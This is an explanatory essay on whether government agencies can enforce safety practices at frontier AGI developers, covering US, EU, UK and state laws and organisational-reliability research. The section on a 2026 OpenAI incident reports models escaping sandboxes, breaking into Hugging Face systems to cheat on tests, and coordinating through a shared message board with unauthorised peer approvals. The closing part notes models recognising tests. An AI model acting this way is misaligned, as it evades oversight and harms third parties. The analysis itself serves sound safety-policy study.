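# Can government agencies secure the safety practices that AGI development needs?

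## The question, and the agencies that exist today

A regulatory agency is a public body that carries out a law by supervising the companies the law covers. Legislatures write statutes in general terms, and the agency fills in the technical rules, gathers information, checks what companies do and penalises those that break the rules. For example, staff at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash cars into walls with dummies inside, publish what they learn and set national safety standards. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a news report of November 2026, contrasts this with the testing of AI models, which is voluntary for American companies.

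Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ and none is official. The companies most likely to build it are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some lawmakers have avoided the word AGI and used criteria that officials can count. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, together with its affiliates. A federal bill of September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, uses abilities instead. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026),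 its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Such abilities are much harder to establish than a count of operations, which officials can check fairly easily, but they are more closely related to the danger because the count reveals little about what a model can do.

Whether a well-designed law makes AGI companies safer depends partly on administrative capacity, which is an agency's ability to carry out its legal task, given its staff, money, information, powers and independence. It also depends on whether complying with the law is enough to make a company safe. Much of the safety in hazardous work comes from organisational quality, meaning the habits, leadership, skills and incentives that make a company act safely when no rule or inspector compels it. California's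 legislators acknowledged this in the opening findings of SB 53, where they wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

### From a statute to a change in conduct

SB 53 leaves much to the people who administer it. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses to identify dangerous models, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. The act sets no minimum standard for these approaches, so a developer can meet the duty by writing a modest framework and following it.

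The company must also report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. It must send the office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies.

From that point, officials have to set up the reporting channel, read what arrives, notice what a summary leaves out and ask about it. If something is wrong, they have to persuade the Attorney General, who enforces the act's civil penalty, to bring a case. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should implement the act, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) identify several choices that will shape the state's handling of AI risk for years: which companies the policies should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents by urgency.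 On their account, the law relies on companies to devise their own risk management and empowers government bodies to verify what the companies claim. That reliance begins as soon as the statute takes effect, but the claims are verified only if an office does the work.

Six things therefore have to go right between the statute and safer conduct.

1. The rule covers the danger. SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that broke into another company's systems, hurt nobody and did less than a billion dollars of damage could fall outside the reporting duty.
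2. The agency has competent staff, able to read a developer's risk assessment and see what is missing from it.
3. The agency learns the facts. Most of them sit inside the company, which decides what goes into a summary.
4. The agency judges the facts rightly. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier tests checked only the end result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Such a test can pass an agent that made a huge mistake on the way.
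5. The agency acts in time. California's 15-day limit covers only the company's report, and the agency's own work starts after it.
6. The company changes what it does, and changes more than its paperwork.

An agency can do well on everything, including timely action, while a company it regulates files perfect reports but takes careless risks. A company may also be careful for reasons unrelated to its regulator, and the regulator's record will still look good.

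### An illustrative calculation

Success requires every step, so moderate reliability at each one can give poor reliability overall. Take some invented figures, purely as an illustration. Suppose the rule covers the danger in 80% of cases, and suppose that competent staff, knowledge of the facts, sound judgement and timely action each hold in 80% of cases too, all independently of one another. The chance that all five hold is then

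0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or about one case in three. The company's own response does not enter into this and could only lower the figure. A perfect statute, one that covered the danger every time, would raise the result to 0.8⁴, which is about 41%.

The assumption that the five steps are independent is hard to defend. An agency with able staff will find out more, judge better and probably move sooner. Success at one step can also make success at another less likely, since officials who take longer over a judgement act later. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed could be anywhere from zero, if each step fails in a different fifth of cases, to 80%, if the steps always succeed or fail together. Nobody has measured the real figure. But if failures do tend to occur together, a shared cause such as low pay or weak political backing deserves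 more attention than any single step.

The calculation also counts only lapses that occur, so it misses any that companies avoid because they expect an inspection. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives an example from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The European Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but according to Christoph, platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality changed their approach. This is one observer's interpretation, not a measurement. Deterrence works best on lapses that managers can foresee and choose to avoid, and does little about a flaw in a model that nobody at the company has noticed.

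### Legal powers as of December 2026

The European Union has given its regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, the widest powers. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), the office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce the rules on most other AI systems. The office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

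Christoph describes the office's powers as a sequence. The office can first demand documents. If these are insufficient, or if a panel of independent scientists raises an alert about systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and require access to it, including the source code. Where it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the market. Before taking these steps, it can also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments there to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. The office does not license models, so a developer can release one without its approval, and the office acts afterwards.

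In the United States, federal oversight of frontier models rests on voluntary agreements. The main technical body is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute and has since changed its name twice, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI all let CAISSI evaluate their models. CAISSI does not license models or control their release, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, for classified tests of cyber capabilities, but they may decline. In September President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By November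 his administration had not explained how it would monitor them, the Associated Press reported.

The federal government can use older powers to restrict a model. The Asia Society analysis describes an order under export-control law that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 because of concern that foreign adversaries might bypass the model's safeguards. The Commerce Department's export-control officials handled the order, which gave CAISSI no new authority.

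The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests frontier models and has no regulatory powers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) uses the same size thresholds as SB 53 but takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write regulations, including further reporting duties. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to this office.

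| Body | Demand documents? | Test models? | Block a release? | Fine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, with compulsory access | No prior approval; can require restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes, through the Commission: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| CAISSI (US) | No | By agreement only | No | No |
| UK AISI | No | By agreement only | No | No |
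| California: Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General (SB 53) | Receives the reports that the act requires | No power in the act | No power in the act | Yes, through the Attorney General: up to $1 million |
| New York: new financial-services office and Attorney General (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Receives required reports; can add reporting duties by regulation | No power in the act | No power in the act | Yes: Attorney General up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; office $1,000 a day over disclosure statements |

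Illinois has its own law, SB 315, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count the state's framework among those that California's SB 53 inspired. Illinois officials' powers may still differ from those of their California counterparts. New York borrowed much of California's wording, but its law has a shorter deadline, higher fines and an office with rule-making powers.

The Asia Society analysis describes an "expertise-authority gap" in Washington and Beijing, where the officials who know how to evaluate models lack authority and those with authority lack the knowledge. The gap also exists outside those two capitals. CAISI and UK AISI can test a model but cannot compel anything. Under SB 53, California can seek a penalty but has no power to test the model at issue. Only the AI Office can do both, and Christoph considers it badly short of resources. The penalties also differ greatly in size. A fine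 of three per cent of Alphabet's worldwide turnover would exceed €9 billion by Christoph's reckoning, while Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* gives $1 million as the ceiling under SB 53.

### The November 2026 elections

The US midterm elections did more to change who can question AI companies than who can make law. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). When the new Congress convenes in January 2027, they will control its committees, which can hold hearings and subpoena documents that CAISSI can only request. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

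Legislation is harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, including at least four Republicans, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. The podcast host Rob Wiblin notes that overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, 11 more senators and about 30 more representatives than the Democrats have. The National Law Review expects the result to make federal pre-emption far less likely, meaning a national statute that overrides state laws. State laws such as California's would then continue to set the baseline.

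Crowell & Moring report that the FRONTIER Act, a pending bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in June 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No US body in the table has this power. The bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is reworking it so that it would override only weaker state laws, but Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the US still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December.

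## The safety practices that AGI development is said to need

SB 53 sets no minimum for a developer's safety framework, so an official who wants to judge one needs a standard from elsewhere. People who expect AGI to be dangerous have listed what a responsible project would need, and researchers who study organisations have described how aircraft carriers and power stations avoid accidents. Engineers have routines for building things that must work the first time. These groups disagree about how much is needed and whether older methods apply to AI at all. Events at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 provide some evidence on both questions.

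### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

The most demanding list comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. An AI researcher asked him what a good AGI project would look like, and he answered with six requirements, describing "token", "improving" and "adequate" performance on each. He wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* in November 2017, and MIRI published it with light edits in May 2022.

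Trustworthy command concerns who controls the project and any AGI it builds, in law and in practice. A project reaches the token level if the people in charge do not oppose the very idea of alignment, which means making an AI system behave as its developers intend. It improves if a contract transfers control of the technology from the board to researchers who understand the danger. At the adequate level, every board member also understands the danger. The board would not object to the technical leaders being prepared to erase the disks if the board suddenly decided to publish the system.

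Research closure means that the project keeps its discoveries secret by default. In a token version, staff may decline to publish, though colleagues find this slightly presumptuous. In an adequate project, everyone agrees to secrecy and shares information only with those who need it. Operational security protects the project against theft. Token security stops strangers from walking around the building. Adequate security means that even a major government would need an unusual effort to steal the code unnoticed. Yudkowsky thinks this implies screening all staff as if for a government clearance and running the AGI in a guarded server room with no connection to outside networks.

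He considers a project's commitment to the common good adequate if its leaders prioritize not destroying humanity over everything else that seems to them a good idea. They should also have an explicit long-run goal close to "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. A mission statement about humility does not meet this standard, which he sets high because he expects the operators of the first AGI to have a veto over how anyone uses such power afterwards.

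Yudkowsky considers the alignment mindset the hardest requirement. In his view, an adequate project has a technical leader who has shown the ability to invent deep new safety measures and who has almost unlimited political capital inside the organisation. The project also writes down the assumptions its safety depends on and monitors whether they remain true. But people with an ordinary level of caution may be unable to recognise someone who sees risks that they miss, or to tell useful worry from empty talk about risk. Yudkowsky knew of no instructions that would let a weak organisation improve regardless of who worked there. In 2017 he thought that a new project would essentially have to rely on him or his colleague Nate Soares, though the researcher Paul Christiano might also serve. An agency cannot write a regulation that supplies the right person, and its officials would have the same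 difficulty recognising one.

The last requirement is resources. An adequate project has a two-year lead over everyone else, so that it can spend time on safety without falling behind. Few competition authorities would want to help a company gain such a lead.

Yudkowsky's thresholds for secrecy and security depend on his forecast that, for at least a year, a project would have an AGI that it could not yet safely use to stop others from causing a disaster, while anyone who stole the code could remove the safeguards and cause one. A reader who finds this unlikely could accept much less secrecy. A project that tells even its own staff only what they need to know will also be harder for regulators to inspect.

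Yudkowsky argues for the six requirements but offers no data. Others who shared his outlook agreed about how far companies fell short. In the 2022 discussion under his essay, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that no existing project was anywhere near adequate on all six. Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, thought that no AI company had adequate infrastructure for safely deploying AGI.

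### Being ready to stop

In *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, Arnold (2023) later focused on one family of plans, which included OpenAI's at the time. A company following such a plan builds a weak AI and uses it to find ways of aligning a stronger one. It then makes its systems more powerful step by step, keeping each under control with the techniques it has so far. If the next system would be too dangerous, the company pauses until it has a better method.

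Arnold assumes for the sake of argument that the technical steps can work, and asks what the pause requires of the company. Before each increase in power, someone has to ask concretely whether the next system is safe to run, for instance whether it might copy itself onto the internet and start acquiring resources. An indefinite halt has to be a real possibility every time. Everyone in a position of power must also see being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. He includes leading engineers, since they could take their ideas to another company. Arnold thinks a team without this readiness is in effect planning to build AGI and cause a catastrophe.

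He gives several reasons why companies will find this hard:

- Careful work is slow and annoying. Staff who do not believe in the risk will get round the procedures, and some will have learned from earlier jobs that many security procedures are for show.
- The signs that it is time to pause are subtle, and people are bad at noticing things that would force them to abandon a major plan.
- A pause leaves people without work. Managers must find them something to do just when they need to think about the dangerous system, and employees who fear for their jobs will push against stopping.
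- Researchers who disagree with a pause can leave and continue elsewhere.
- Product teams that never accepted the plan may carry on while the safety team slows down.

Arnold concludes that organisational readiness must be among a company's top three priorities. The managers he spoke to informally seemed to rank it around seventh. He bases his conclusion on a decade of trying to change how groups work, and admits that he may not be able to argue for it persuasively.

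His account of biological laboratories bears more directly on regulation. A former laboratory worker told him that the field has many rules, with higher standards for labs doing more dangerous experiments. But workers tended to do as little for safety as they could get away with, and leaders argued for placing their lab in the least demanding category available. This is one person's description, but AI developers that classify their own models face the same incentive.

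Some of what Arnold wants can go into written procedures. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out such procedures for a hypothetical project under direct US government control. Technical teams would report to the leadership at fixed intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prescribed list. The thresholds for reporting would be well below those for pausing, to leave time for a decision. Both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. To move to the next stage, the project would have to present a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough), and a board of technical experts would have the legal authority to refuse permission. Staff who disagreed could use a dissent channel, where a representative would speak for them to keep them anonymous.

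One of Hastings-Woodhouse's models for urgent reports is CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president and other senior officials. According to a declassified history, in its first year CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Procedures can evidently speed up a message, but Arnold's argument is mostly about a separate question, whether the people who receive it are willing to stop.

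### What high-reliability organisations do

Some organisations seem to sustain this kind of attention for years. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations because they run hazardous, complex operations with far fewer serious failures than expected. The original studies looked at aircraft carrier flight decks, an air traffic control centre, and electrical power generation and transmission. Weick and Sutcliffe drew five principles from this work in *Managing the Unexpected* (2015).

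1. Preoccupation with failure. Staff report errors, and managers treat a small lapse as a possible symptom of a larger weakness. A long run of success is a reason for concern because it breeds complacency.
2. Reluctance to simplify. People resist the first explanation that makes an odd event look familiar, and search for evidence against it.
3. Sensitivity to operations. Managers pay close attention to how the work is going minute by minute, including its imperfections.
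4. Commitment to resilience. The organisation builds spare skills and capacity so that it can contain an error and recover from it.
5. Deference to expertise. In a crisis, decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

The principles share the view that accidents develop from problems that are easy to fix early on, when the signs are hard to see, and difficult to fix by the time the signs are plain. Weick and Sutcliffe illustrate this with Washington Mutual, an American bank that failed in September 2008. In 2003 its compliance department reviewed 270 loans made by its high-risk lending arm and found critical errors in 40% of them, but the bank kept expanding that business. Its chief risk officer resigned after failing to limit loans made without proof of income. When his successor warned the chief executive that a regulator was about to downgrade the bank,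 the chief executive replied that he did not like to hear bad news and walked out. The bank had a compliance department, a risk officer and a regulator, but the warnings still had little effect.

It is less certain that the five principles cause reliability. Weick and Sutcliffe acknowledge that the three original organisations were the best of their class, and a study of excellent organisations cannot show whether mediocre ones have the same habits. Their account of Washington Mutual was written after the bank failed, when they already knew which warnings had mattered. They also caution that managing the unexpected involves more than going down a checklist. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) similarly describes safety as an emergent property, which an organisation cannot establish once and then rely on because new threats keep appearing. An inspector who confirms that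 a company has an error-reporting system learns fairly little about whether staff are afraid to use it.

Changing an organisation in this direction appears to take years. Arnold found that hospitals had made the most visible attempt. Around 2007, some American healthcare organisations examined how often they accidentally killed patients and set out to copy the nuclear aircraft carriers. Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals, published a graph showing its rate of serious safety events falling over about eight years of changes in management and culture. Arnold does not know exactly what the rate measures, because the report is vague. He calls his reading of the graph optimistic and is unsure whether to believe the healthcare industry's wider claims of success.

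One self-reported graph from one hospital group cannot establish how long such a change takes elsewhere. Still, hospitals had advantages that AI developers lack. Everyone in a hospital wants to avoid killing patients, and staff usually find out when treatment goes wrong. A developer that began in late 2026 and needed the same eight years would finish in late 2034. By the time Arnold wrote, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had estimated about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

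### Would ordinary engineering practice be enough?

In Twitter posts in 2021 and 2022, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that adopting the safety practices common in other engineering professions would be enough. He called the wholesale rejection of those practices one of the dumbest mistakes that very smart people had ever made. He wanted AI developers to write a proper specification, hundreds of pages long, stating the required behaviour and the acceptable error in each area of use.

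This would be good news for regulators, who have long checked products against specifications. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains why he disagrees in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. His colleagues there, though not Byrnes himself, built high-reliability systems, including guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and a sensor package for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere.

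As he describes it, such engineers start by establishing what the device must do and the conditions it must survive. They then build models that predict its overall performance from the properties of its parts, including what happens when a part fails. Next they run simulations and laboratory tests, mainly to produce measurements they can compare with the models, because a mismatch reveals something nobody had thought of. A device that passes a test may still worry its designers if the measurements differ from the prediction. The process also includes careful assembly, inspection and the study of near misses, and it relies on staff who care about getting things right when nobody is watching.

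AGI makes the first step difficult. Byrnes imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business because the idea did not exist. Such an AGI would be valuable because it would work out things that its owners could not have described in advance. A bridge designer can state how far a bridge may sway in a given wind, but no one can write an equivalent specification for this AGI.

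Byrnes argues that specifying what an AGI must not do, such as break the law, is not enough, because a capable system held to the letter of a list of rules will find loopholes however long the list is. If developers can get the system to obey the spirit of a rule, the list hardly needs more than one item. Nobody yet knows how to make a system obey either the letter or the spirit of a rule with the assurance that engineers expect of a bridge.

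Another objection is that AI improves gradually, so developers can test each version and correct it. Byrnes replies that every safe test differs from the situation that matters, where AGIs act freely in the world and could entrench their power. In an exchange with a commenter, he compared this to a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track. Predicting how the car will behave at high speed in cold rain would require a deeper understanding of the car, since little can be inferred from its reliability on the track.

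The commenters raised fair points against him. One noted that much of the safety work on current models does consist of writing long specifications of how they should behave, which helps explain why Achiam's approach seems natural to people who do that work. Another suggested specifying the dangerous states a system must never enter, a method from industrial accident prevention that does not require a full account of correct behaviour. A third thought that a data centre full of AI systems, most of them well behaved, would allow the redundancy that engineers use to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

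Byrnes and Achiam agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Byrnes regards the engineers' practices as the bare minimum for getting a new system right the first time, and he hopes someone will find a way to apply them to an AGI's motives. He doubts that AI companies have the ability, culture, time or even desire to do so. The two disagree about whether anyone can yet write the specification. An agency could demand one and test against it if Achiam is right. But if Byrnes is right, a company could satisfy that agency completely and still release something that behaves disastrously in conditions no one tested.

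### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' ability to find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this, largely to try to cheat on test problems it could not solve. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

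OpenAI ran the models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. It had tested and validated their design, but the models escaped by combining several previously unknown flaws in a shared service. Agents meant to work separately also used that service as a message board to pool their discoveries. This supports Byrnes, because the models behaved in ways that the tests had not covered. It also weakens the argument from redundancy. Engineers get reliability from unreliable parts when the parts fail independently, but these agents persuaded one another. One recognised that an action was unauthorised, then went ahead after another posted an approval that it had no right to give. Some agents refused to take part, but this did not stop the rest.

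The monitoring failures were more ordinary. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They covered many of its important training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but the company had not switched them on for these tests. It had also left out protections that are included in the versions its customers use. In later experiments, adding the public product's instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. Both figures probably overstate somewhat how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI was assessing itself and had already improved its monitoring with hindsight.

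People at OpenAI also saw signs of trouble well before July. In late May, an internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed the known hole, rebuilt the service and let testing resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. On 20 July, about seven weeks after the first observation, OpenAI connected its models to the attack.

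Weick and Sutcliffe's principles fit this sequence closely. Staff treated the outage as only an outage and repaired it, and the people who had seen something stranger did not make the decision. Passing on that observation required no advance in alignment science, which supports Achiam's position. Good engineering routine would probably have prevented or shortened this incident, but it would not have fixed the underlying problem, since OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating through unintended routes. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security.

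Much of this account comes from OpenAI, although outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped it validate its findings. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis of the agents' behaviour, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the observation in May, the alert in June and the decision to repair the service and carry on. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release.

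OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. A company under commercial pressure will notice that expense every day, including during long periods when nothing goes wrong.

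### The pauses of 2026

The incident also led to the kind of halt that Arnold had thought companies would find so difficult. OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August under new security requirements, while some smaller experiments remained paused.

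OpenAI separately slowed work on Astra, a model it thought might be able to attack well-defended computer systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would delay Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required. On 1 September OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release. In one of its tests, which recreated the temptation behind the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, though OpenAI had warned that future incidents may not resemble the last one. Later in September the Associated Press reported that the company had again paused training of its latest models, after its agents probed US government websites.

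Anthropic said in an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. But the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect that February had dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

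So frontier developers can stop, at least briefly and at considerable cost. This evidence doesn't refute Arnold's claim, which was about indefinite pauses that begin before any harm has occurred. OpenAI's first halt came after its models had broken into another company, and it restarted its largest run less than six weeks after tracing the attack. The companies also decided for themselves what to pause and when to resume. Anthropic's change of policy fits Yudkowsky's reason for including resources among his requirements. A company that is barely ahead expects a pause to give a rival the lead, so its willingness to stop depends on its competitors' actions as well as its own character.

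### What an outsider could check

An inspector with access to OpenAI's files could have established in June that the monitors did not cover the cybersecurity tests. Only an inspector working on site could have seen how the on-call staff weighed an ambiguous alert. Neither inspector could know for certain whether the company's leaders would accept a two-year pause. The table sorts the practices by whether an inspector could verify them from files, only by being on site, or not with certainty by either means. Some placements are debatable, and the first column assumes that the company keeps honest and complete records.

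| Subject | An outsider can check from records | An outsider can check only by being present | Rests on judgement or motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Who legally controls the models; whether the board can refuse a training run or release | Whether executives bring hard decisions to the board in time | Whether directors understand the danger |
| Secrecy and security | Staff screening, access lists, isolation of servers | Whether staff work around the controls when they are busy | Whether staff would keep a valuable discovery secret |
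| Stopping | Written thresholds; who may halt a run; times of past alerts and halts | How on-call staff treat an unclear warning | Whether everyone with influence would accept an indefinite pause |
| Monitoring | Which runs the monitors cover; how quickly staff answered alerts | Whether reviewers examine an alert or merely close it | Whether the monitors look for the right dangers |
| Learning from failure | Incident and near-miss reports; completed repairs | Whether junior staff speak up and experts can overrule managers | Whether leaders want to hear bad news |
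| Alignment work | Written safety assumptions; test results; specifications | Whether the technical leader prevails in disputes with product teams | Whether that leader's understanding is deep enough |
| Common good | Charter and public commitments | How leaders discuss safety when a launch is at stake | Whether they would give up profit or power to avoid a catastrophe |
| Resources | Computing power, staff and money assigned to safety | Whether safety teams keep those resources as a deadline approaches | Whether the company would spend a lead over its rivals on safety |

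## Turning a practice into a rule that can be enforced

Most people who describe a responsible AGI project want its leaders to stop training when the safeguards are inadequate. Officials can't enforce that until somebody decides what counts as a safeguard, how good it must be, who judges it and when. Lawmakers can settle these questions in several ways, which differ in what they require officials to know.

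### Four forms of safety rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether the government steps in at the planning, acting or output stage of a company's work.

A prescriptive rule applies to the acting stage and names the equipment or steps a company must use. Whoever writes it has to know which measure works at nearly every company covered and expect the technology to stay fairly stable. Inspection is easy because inspectors only check that the measure is in place. Coglianese and Lazer warn that such rules demand too much of some companies and too little of others, and can remove the incentive to look for better measures.

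A performance rule sets the result a company must achieve and lets the company choose the method. A limit on workers' exposure to a chemical is one example. Officials don't need to understand the production process, but they must be able to measure the result or something closely tied to it. American meat inspectors long relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff" that was poorly suited to detecting microbes.

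A management-based rule requires a company to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry processors to identify every point where they could control a hazard, set their own limit for each point and write down what they would do if they exceeded it. Regulators wrote similar rules for American chemical plants after a 1984 accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Officials applying such a rule must know what a competent plan contains and whether staff follow it. Coglianese and Lazer admit that people often disagree about what good management is.

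They think the case for this form is strongest where companies or their technology vary too much for a standard measure, and where the government cannot measure the result at reasonable cost. Frontier AI fits both conditions fairly well. There are only a few developers, but their methods change within months, and officials cannot count catastrophes that have not happened. But the benefit depends on whether the government can get companies to take the public's interest seriously in their plans and then carry them out.

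The fourth form is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. A management plan describes what a company will do, while a safety case must show that those measures are enough. The official reviewing it must follow the argument, test the evidence and think of failures the company left out, which takes more expertise than reviewing any of the other forms. Safety cases come from older hazardous industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), where some became a paperwork exercise.

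### One practice, four drafts

The drafts below are illustrations and do not come from any law. Each is meant to make a developer stop training when its safeguards are inadequate.

| Form | Draft rule | What an official must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The developer shall pause a training run unless its staff show, within 30 minutes of a high-priority alert, that the alert is false. | When the alert arrived, what staff found and when the run stopped |
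| Performance | The developer shall not continue training a model that tries to attack surrounding systems in more than 1 in 1,000 test trials. | The true rate, and whether the trials resemble real conditions |
| Management-based | The developer shall publish the conditions under which it will stop training, and shall follow them. | What the plan requires, and whether the company did it |
| Safety case | The developer shall not start or continue a frontier training run until the agency accepts its argument that the safeguards are adequate. | Whether the argument is sound and the evidence complete |

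The prescriptive draft borrows the rule OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face incident. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, so a run might continue for about an hour before anyone has to stop it. OpenAI applies the rule to training and tests that involve tools, for models of "Sol capability or higher". Sol is an OpenAI model, so an agency would need a different threshold for other developers.

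A company could comply with this draft by adjusting its monitor so that few alerts counted as high priority, or by pausing the run and restarting it a minute later. A model that did something dangerous would stay in training if it didn't set off an alert, or if nobody was monitoring it, as in OpenAI's tests in July. The agency would therefore need a second rule requiring monitors on every run, and probably a third on how sensitive they must be.

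The performance draft is harder to evade in theory, but testing compliance takes many trials. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting an attack in each trial, the chance that it makes no attempt in 3,000 independent trials is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester therefore needs roughly 3,000 trials without an attempt to be 95% confident that the rate is below a limit of 1 in 1,000. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 such trials.

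Those trials are informative only if the model behaves the same way elsewhere. A company could train a model on tasks very close to the official test until it passed, without changing its behaviour in other situations. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track such recognition and set thresholds at which it would block a run.

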